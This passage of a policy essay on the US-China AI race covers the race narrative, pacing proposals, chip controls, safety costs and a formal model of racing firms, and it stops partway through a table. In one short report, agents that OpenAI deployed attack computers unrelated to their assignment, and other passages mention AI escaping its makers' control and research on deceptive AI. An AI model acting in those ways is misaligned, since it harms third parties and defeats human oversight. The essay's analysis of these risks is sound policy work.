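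JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American focus on frontier models and the Chinese focus on wide use as different bets on how the contest will be won. If frontier progress slowed, the American bet would look worse, and Washington would have reason to put more effort into the areas where China is strong. The two countries would then compete more directly than they do now.

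China's advantage in these areas is less certain than it sounds. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares surveys that contradict each other. A 2024 survey found that 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI. A 2025 McKinsey survey put the two regions almost level, at 56% and 57%, and Microsoft estimated later that year that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. China's lead in factory robots is much clearer, with 2,027,200 in operation in 2024 compared with 393,700 in the United States.

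Electricity is another supposed Chinese advantage, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that industry consumes almost two-thirds of it and that power is of little use without advanced chips. She also doubts that China has an advantage in talent, since of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Her evidence makes it unlikely that China could use a slowdown to surge ahead at the frontier, but it doesn't rule out gains from robots or exports. Qian herself thinks that American anxiety responds only weakly to measurements, and people who hear that China is months behind on models can still worry about its electricity supply.

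### Whether the new contest would endanger safety

A contest over prices and robots could still be less dangerous than a race to AGI. A robot maker that spends three extra months on testing loses about three months of sales, but a government that believes the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage thinks the same delay could mean losing everything. In the simple game from the first section, where winning was worth 10, a side gained nothing by racing against a restrained rival once the chance of disaster reached 10%. If winning means only a larger share of the market and is worth 2, that threshold falls to about 2%, so each side would reject some gambles it would once have taken, even if relations between them did not improve.

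The British patent data suggest that ordinary competition can be hurried too. The reply is also weaker where an early lead locks customers in, because the contest to become the standard supplier then has something like a finish line in each market, even if it has none overall. Once a country has built its hospitals and factories around one company's AI, switching is expensive, and JPMorganChase argues that China is gaining ground in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

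Price wars create a different problem, because safety work costs money. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a warning from Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea that China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. He blames low margins on a brutal price war in a market with more than 1,100 large language models. Unprofitable companies have little money for tests that customers don't ask for. They might still pay for reliability, since a factory owner will notice a robot that drops things, but customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against a model helping a stranger attack a power grid.

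Cheaper models could also spread existing dangers. Chinese developers save memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which Brookings notes may allow capable models to run on personal devices. If the most capable systems stopped improving while costs kept falling, testers would have longer to study them, but more people could run copies that no company supervised.

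## The case that the race is largely an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes an assumption behind most of the arguments so far, that both countries want to reach AGI or superintelligence first. His article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He objects to the race narrative, the public claim that the United States and China are racing to advanced AI and that one of them will win. He writes elsewhere that the superintelligence version of this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this judgement and largely share it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an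 AI Race*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only that China is trying to build superintelligence first. He accepts that the two countries compete over AI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

### How the story spread

The story began in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Vladimir Putin said that year that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By 2019 that view was commonplace in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps*, an early warning about talk of an AI arms race from CNAS, a Washington think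 tank.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an even earlier warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers, and worried that developers would cut corners. They also conceded that the narrative reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

American executives were already using competition with China as an argument. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars of public money in 2017, warning American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The story depends on what officials told a reporter. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said in public testimony to the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as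 facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

The idea of a race reached US government policy before most people had used a chatbot. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces those restrictions partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling access to chips. He writes that its supporters first wanted to prevent misuse by anyone and came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022.

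According to Transformer, the idea spread in Washington after ChatGPT that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the winner a "decisive strategic advantage". The Lowy Institute traces that phrase to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Transformer's evidence is mainly overlapping careers, grants and reporters' background conversations with Biden's officials. It shows that people who expected AGI soon had access to the White House, but not how much their views mattered compared with older worries about Chinese power. When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the case for protecting computing technologies in 2022, he listed microelectronics and quantum systems alongside AI.

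The documents from 2024 are more explicit. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay whose chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* presents the race to AGI as a matter of the free world's survival. In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation shows that the narrative had reached an official body. It is much weaker evidence about China, because critics found little evidence in the commission's report that Beijing had such a programme.

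### Who gains from the story

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the lobbying. Much of Transformer's article is based on the paper, and Transformer's editor is one of the co-authors, so the two are not independent evidence, but many of the documents they cite are public. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "must win the AI war". OpenAI's comments on the government's AI Action Plan that year mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including those on data centres and copyright. Other companies used China to argue against state AI laws.

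Several of these people had money at stake. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir, a software company that made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

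A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Aschenbrenner may have bought chip stocks because he believed his own essay. Dario Amodei's change of view is also hard to attribute to money alone. Triolo points out that in 2017 Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei now wants democracies to get powerful AI first. He may have changed his mind because his company benefits from that position, or because AI became much more powerful and China much better at it.

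The companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race narrative. Anthropic says America must win and should therefore deny China advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. If the narrative were a single industry plan, its promoters would presumably agree on what to do. It seems more likely that many people in Washington believe the narrative and the rest find it useful. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

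### What China seems to want

China's published plans give little sign of a race to AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, which is about using AI across the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine smarter than people. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

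The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of whether it is racing than its publications. If China were rushing to AGI by the American route, it would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few large projects, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues write that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

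Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has made it his company's goal, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called it Alibaba's primary objective. The usual objection is that Chinese companies have far less money than American ones. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Alibaba is a large company, and DeepSeek's success with limited computing power makes funding a poor guide to how close a company can get to AGI.

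Scientists who doubt the American approach to AGI do not always doubt the goal. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks that making language models ever larger will not produce AGI. He argues that true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. Some of China's leading scientists regard robots as the way to reach AGI, so an American who saw only the country's robots and factory software could wrongly conclude that it had no interest in AGI.

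Amadori and colleagues also see signs of growing interest from the Chinese state, including a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics and reports that officials warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States. Both fit ordinary industrial policy and fear of espionage as well as they fit a race to AGI.

Chinese leaders used conciliatory diplomatic language in 2026. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that when Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington that September, the two agreed that their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". They also agreed to use official talks on AI to prevent its misuse. Such statements are easy to make, and a government that was behind would have reason to make them whatever its plans.

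On balance, the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of Beijing's policy up to 2026 better than the commission's. It doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody in China is racing.

### Could China be racing in secret?

A state can race without saying so. The Manhattan Project was secret, and a Chinese equivalent probably would be too. But secrecy on that scale can leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Leading Chinese AI companies still publish research and release models that anyone can download, and a project large enough to overtake the American companies would need huge numbers of chips that China has had trouble getting. A secret programme is possible, but treating official silence as evidence of one makes the theory impossible to test.

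A more serious objection is that China's intentions may matter less than its abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the American frontier in July 2026. If Chinese leaders concluded next year that AGI was decisive, they could direct money, electricity and chips to companies that were already close to the frontier. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI. Intentions can change in a week, but it takes years to build chip factories and train researchers, so a cautious American planner prepares for what China could do.

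This is a good reason to watch Chinese developers closely and protect American models from theft, but a weaker reason to announce that a race is already under way, since the announcement could itself change Beijing's mind. The objection does weaken one criticism of the race narrative. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, an academic review, lists the complaint that such talk exaggerates China's AI capabilities. With the gap down to months, that complaint is much less persuasive than the one about China's aims.

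### How a false belief starts a real race

The trust dilemma in the first section shows how a mistaken belief can come true. Its payoffs were 0 for mutual restraint, −18 for mutual racing, −10 for racing alone and −26 for holding back alone. Suppose American leaders think there is a probability q that China is racing. Their expected payoffs are:

holding back: −26q

racing: −10(1 − q) − 18q

Racing looks better once q is above 10/18, or about 56%. Suppose China is holding back but American leaders put q at 70%. They race, because they expect −15.6 from racing and −18.2 from restraint. Chinese leaders see this and race too, since −18 is better than −26. Each country now loses 18 instead of nothing, and anyone who looks at China will see it racing, as the Americans feared. In the prisoner's dilemma, a false belief would make no difference, because both sides race whatever they believe.

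Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap". US intelligence analysts estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

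The United States nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. Some of this was planned before Kennedy took office, so the imaginary gap was not the only cause. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that in 1961 he had no evidence that the Soviet Union intended to build a large force, but he knew it could and prepared for that possibility. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis and the demands of its generals also contributed to this expansion.

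McNamara reasoned from capability, as people now do about China. His reasoning was sensible given what he knew, but it helped produce the large Soviet force he wanted to guard against.

The comparison isn't exact. Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in his missiles, whereas the Chinese government has not boasted of a lead in AGI. Americans could also use satellites to count launchers, but AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so a false belief about it could last longer.

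In AI, the clearest case of each side provoking the other involves export restrictions. American chip controls pushed China to build its own chip industry, as Kyle Chan told Congress, and by May 2025 China had retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Triolo already calls the AGI race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues make a more cautious argument that fits the evidence better. They say China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence yet but might feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

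The American belief in a race can also shift opinion within China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes how the narrative could do harm even if no Chinese leader ever decides to race.

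### Whether slower progress would end the story

American executives were already warning about China in 2017 and 2018, when chatbots were poor and few people in Washington thought about AGI. Zuckerberg's example was facial recognition. Slower progress should calm leaders if they race because they think AGI is close, but the race story worked before fast progress began, so it could presumably still work if progress slowed.

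The change of administration in 2025 offers a partial test, because several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near but still described AI as a race, with a different goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. Trump himself said in July 2025 that "America is the country that started the AI race", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

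The administration did change its policy, however, and later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That would make little sense to someone who expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would dominate the world. Nvidia had also lobbied for the change, so doubts about AGI don't fully explain it. Still, a belief that AGI was further off seems to have weakened the case for denying China chips without changing the language of rivalry.

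A slowdown might therefore remove some of the more dangerous reasons for racing without reducing talk of a race. People who promote the race story would also have fewer alarming events to point to. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, David Sacks immediately cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But companies that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would need customers more than ever if their models stopped improving, and they could look for business from a government worried about China.

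## The case for securing a lead before slowing down

Some of the Americans who warn about China are also afraid of AI itself. They expect a frontier developer will sometimes need to stop and fix something dangerous, and they think it can do so only if no rival is close behind. So they want the United States to get well ahead first and then use its lead to be careful.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in his 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" and wanted the United States to have it first. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable room for safety work while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, but a lead of one or two months would leave almost none. He also believed that researchers could solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend,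 within months. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for this optimism. If alignment takes several years, even a lead of one or two years would be too short.

### How much delay a lead allows

A leader that stops for three months while its rival carries on loses a quarter of a 12-month lead, but three quarters of a four-month lead. The US lead was much closer to four months than to 12 when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

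The leader may need to slow down more than once because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, AI could cause a catastrophe at several stages, including long after AGI arrives. If the leader takes three extra months on every generation of models and its rival takes none, a 12-month lead is gone after four generations, and a four-month lead is gone during the second. A leader that wants to stay careful therefore needs some way to rebuild its lead.

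This calculation may overstate the loss, because Chinese companies can't train on the answers of an unreleased American model. If imitation explains much of China's speed, an American delay would slow China too, unless a spy copies the model first.

A country's lead also differs from a company's. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are so close together that if one of them stopped for three months, it might still be ahead of Moonshot but would probably fall behind the other two. The American lead over China is therefore of little use for safety unless the American companies slow down together.

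### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's proposal tries to deal with both problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computers unrelated to their assignment in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

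He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains and protects its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
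3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The second step depends on a lead, because American companies can slow down without China only until China catches up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges this limit. He therefore combines pacing with measures to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

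In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued for democracies to hold a large lead in AI. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic claims that quick action on chips and distillation could put the United States and its allies 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. That lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set norms for AI and more influence in safety talks with Chinese experts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, similarly wants a longer American lead to allow time to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research.

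Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But a leader that is only four months ahead would lose its lead if it alone delayed by a year. Even the lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 would only just cover a delay of a year or two. To gain that much time soon, democracies would have to slow China considerably or persuade it to slow down as well.

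### Building faster or denying chips

The United States can extend its lead by building faster or by making China build more slowly. The two approaches have very different effects on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Suppose systems become dangerous at 30 points above the present frontier on Epoch AI's index, the leader gains 15 points a year, and the rival is 5 points behind. The changes of pace in the table are invented.

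| What changes | Leader's points per year | Rival's points per year | Leader reaches the level | Rival reaches the level | Lead on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 15 | 15 | 24 months | 28 months | 4 months |
| **Leader builds faster** | 20 | 15 | 18 months | 28 months | 10 months |
| **Chip controls slow the rival** | 15 | 10 | 24 months | 42 months | 18 months |
| **Chip controls slow the rival and the leader slows too** | 10 | 10 | 36 months | 42 months | 6 months |

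Building faster lengthens the lead from four months to ten, but the rival still reaches the dangerous level in month 28, so the leader gains no time overall. It spends less time with weaker models, and could then stop just short of the dangerous level and study a nearly finished system for up to ten months. Someone who agrees with Amodei that researchers learn little from weak models might accept that exchange. The plan works only if the leader does stop and the rival doesn't speed up by copying the leader's better models.

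Chip controls postpone the rival's arrival by 14 months. The leader can use part of that time to slow down, and in the last row it takes a year longer than planned and still arrives first. Amodei can therefore ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, which The New Indian Express treats as an unresolved tension. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing country as one that tries to slow its rivals and refuses to slow itself, whereas Amodei wants the United States to slow both its rivals and itself.

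It is unclear whether chip controls could slow China by a third. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. But the controls have had only a modest effect on Chinese models so far. The Decoder reports that an analysis cited in Anthropic's paper puts the total computing power of the Chinese chip-maker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are still close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, so it expects a much wider gap once governments close those routes. If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese researchers have also made important advances of their own, closing those routes will widen the gap less than Anthropic expects.

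### What safety measures cost

Scott Alexander thinks ordinary safety rules would hardly affect the American lead. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers measures such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

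Alexander starts with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, whose annual budgets he puts at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a company would spend $25 million to do similar work itself. He expects GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested 1%. He adds another 1% for outside safety audits and chips that report their location, the measures campaigners are likely to ask for next.

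Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If safety rules raise the cost of training by 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can still train one about 9.8 times as large. He treats the tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% increase shortens it by three to six days.

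The estimate depends on the size of the training run. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion run but 2.5% to that of a $1 billion run, before any allowance for delay. Alexander also considers a case in which each safety measure adds 10% and there are ten of them. Together they would double the cost of training, which by the same conversion would use up about 30% of the lead, or roughly four to seven months.

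Alexander replies that chip exports matter far more. He cites IFP's projection that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling would cut that to ten times as much, and large direct sales of advanced chips would cut it to about twice as much. If the overall US advantage in computing power fell from ten times to two, the lead would shorten by eight to 17 months. A single year's sales wouldn't shorten it that much, because countries also keep the chips they already have. He accuses people who oppose safety rules but support chip sales of ignoring the larger threat to the lead they claim to protect. Washington has since allowed some of those sales.

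The argument is convincing for disclosure and testing. It applies much less to pacing, which would deliberately slow development. A three-month delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the one-to-two-year lead Alexander estimates, and most of a four-month lead. Alexander expects campaigners who want a complete pause to ask for one that also binds China, so he doesn't subtract it from the American lead.

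Some safety measures may even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Alexander expects better security to keep out Chinese spies as well as contain dangerous AI. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

### Whether the rival would speed up

One objection to securing a lead is that China could respond by trying harder, as it already has in chip-making. In the version Alexander considers, domestic chip-making is now about fifth among China's national priorities, and a frightening American lead might move it to first. He thinks that keeping the lead small now in order to have a larger one later is too clever. He also thinks that China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, because it has long wanted to avoid depending on foreign technology.

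That second argument is the better one, but it shows only that China would want its own chips with or without the controls, not that it would spend as much or move as fast without them. Alexander expects domestic production to take a decade or more to pay off, so the controls are most useful if AGI arrives before then. If slower progress pushed AGI 15 years away, China might have a large chip industry by then, and the controls would have given it a stronger reason to build one. A technical slowdown would therefore weaken the case for denying chips now.

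The effect on Beijing also depends on what it thinks the lead is for. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks how a better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

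Amodei hopes that a lead will make China readier to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place forever. He would have the United States threaten to throttle China, and give up the throttling in exchange for a deal that paces both countries. The threat could persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would also give China another reason to become self-sufficient. If the United States offered to relax the controls in exchange for verified restraint, China would have something to gain from agreeing, but the American lead would shrink.

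### Whether the leader would slow down

A company with a lead might use it to go faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic has tried to stay near the front since its founding because it expects rivals to imitate the safety practices of a successful company. He calls this a race to the top and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example also encourages others to race there. He grants that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but thinks that at other times it doesn't.

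Good intentions are a weak safeguard, because investors and customers will press a leader to turn its advantage into sales. Amodei's second essay therefore calls for laws that would require testing and audits, put evaluators inside companies, and limit how much of its own development AI may take over. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Outside auditors would check how companies used that share, and companies would publish almost all the code and results from it, which would make it harder to pass off ordinary product development as safety work. Rules like these could make an American lead safer, but Congress would have to pass them while some members feared that any restraint would help China.

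### When winning is the danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then trying to get it first is dangerous. To be decisive, the advantage would have to come from a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state that saw a rival approaching such a weapon would have good reason to sabotage or attack the rival's data centres first.

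Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals still believed they could win. People who favour racing assume that governments do understand, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. That leaves the third condition, which a large lead would remove. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a 24-month lead would give engineers more time for safety work, but it would also give Beijing more reason to attack before the project is finished.

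They also argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control, and that control would be hardest during the sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage. Even if the makers kept control, the few people who commanded the system could become too powerful for democratic institutions to restrain. They want rival governments to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify that nobody does.

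Supporters of a lead can answer part of this. Amodei wants extra time so that researchers can learn to control AI, and he would slow down before the dangerous point. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their alternative also assumes that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which looks doubtful in 2026. The same companies now sell AI to businesses and develop frontier AI, and The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

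Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, which also weakens the case for a large lead. If the other countries could resist the winner together, a country could risk some caution even with a small lead or none. Amodei's case for securing a lead first is most persuasive if coming second would be disastrous, but Katzke and Futerman's warning about a preventive attack is also most serious in that case.

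Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. A larger American lead makes losing less likely. It also gives developers more time to keep AI under control, if they use the time for that. But a larger lead could make war more likely, because a country that sees its position slipping may act before it is too late, or automate decisions about nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches. They also note the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, but a government that doubted this might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

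They also warn that rival governments are likely to disagree about the balance of AI power, partly because tests of AI's abilities are unreliable. If American officials believe they have a 12-month lead and allow a six-month delay for the sake of caution, but the true lead is four months, the delay will let China pull ahead. If Chinese officials believe the American lead is much larger than it is, they may feel desperate while American officials still think it is too risky to wait.

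## When rivals gain by slowing down: a formal model

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms whose research could end in a disaster for both. Fudenberg, an economist, also modelled patent races in the 1980s.

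In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and resume, which is closer to what people mean by pacing. In their model, firms that care only about profit could keep AI development to a safe speed without a government making them do so if the danger is large enough, though at some levels of danger the firms might also race.

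### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how capable a system can be before it becomes dangerous, given the current state of safety research and institutions. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. The capability of firms that race therefore grows faster than the threshold, while firms that develop at speed g can stay level with it forever.

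There is no risk while the more capable of the two systems is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, rise as the frontier moves further past it, or do both. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up.

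Until a disaster happens, each firm earns:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so the contest isn't zero-sum. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that advances alone by 0.1 raises its profit by 22%. If only its rival advances by that much, its profit falls by about 10%. If both do, each firm's profit rises by about 11%.

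### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose that the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and that the hazard is h everywhere beyond it. Firms also discount future profits at a rate r. Per unit of current profit, the two possible futures are worth:

pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1 / (r + h − (α − β))

Profits grow faster in a race, but the firms may not survive to collect them, so h works like an extra discount on future profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing once h reaches (1 − g)(α − β).

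If the hazard rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety, we can't put a single h in the formula. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard. It is an average of the hazards during the race, with more weight on the early ones.

The cutoff is higher for a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race regardless. The leader's profit grows at α − β if it races too and at only gα − β if it paces, but pacing keeps everyone out of danger while its lead lasts. Racing is better until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

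| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Only racing |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | Both racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Only pacing |

Slowing from 1 to g costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival also slows, the firm gains (1 − g)β. In the middle region, slowing is worthwhile only if the rival slows too, which is the trust dilemma described in the first section. Hassabis and Amodei spoke as if they were in this region.

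In the lowest region, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma and would turn down a mutual slowdown even if they trusted each other completely. The danger may still be far too high for everyone else, but a promise between the firms wouldn't lower it.

In the highest region, racing at every opportunity is no longer a stable plan, because whichever firm got ahead would do better to slow down for a while. But if the frontier has already moved far beyond safety, waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice so much growth that even firms following the pacing strategy keep racing. An early start therefore matters in the same way in every region where pacing is possible.

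### Why one firm's slowdown can fail

When two firms are level and one slows down, the other sets the frontier, so the slower firm loses profit and faces just as much danger as before. A leader has some control over the danger, but only until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. The first two values in the table are theirs, and the third follows from their formulas.

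| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Races** | Races | 0.345 |
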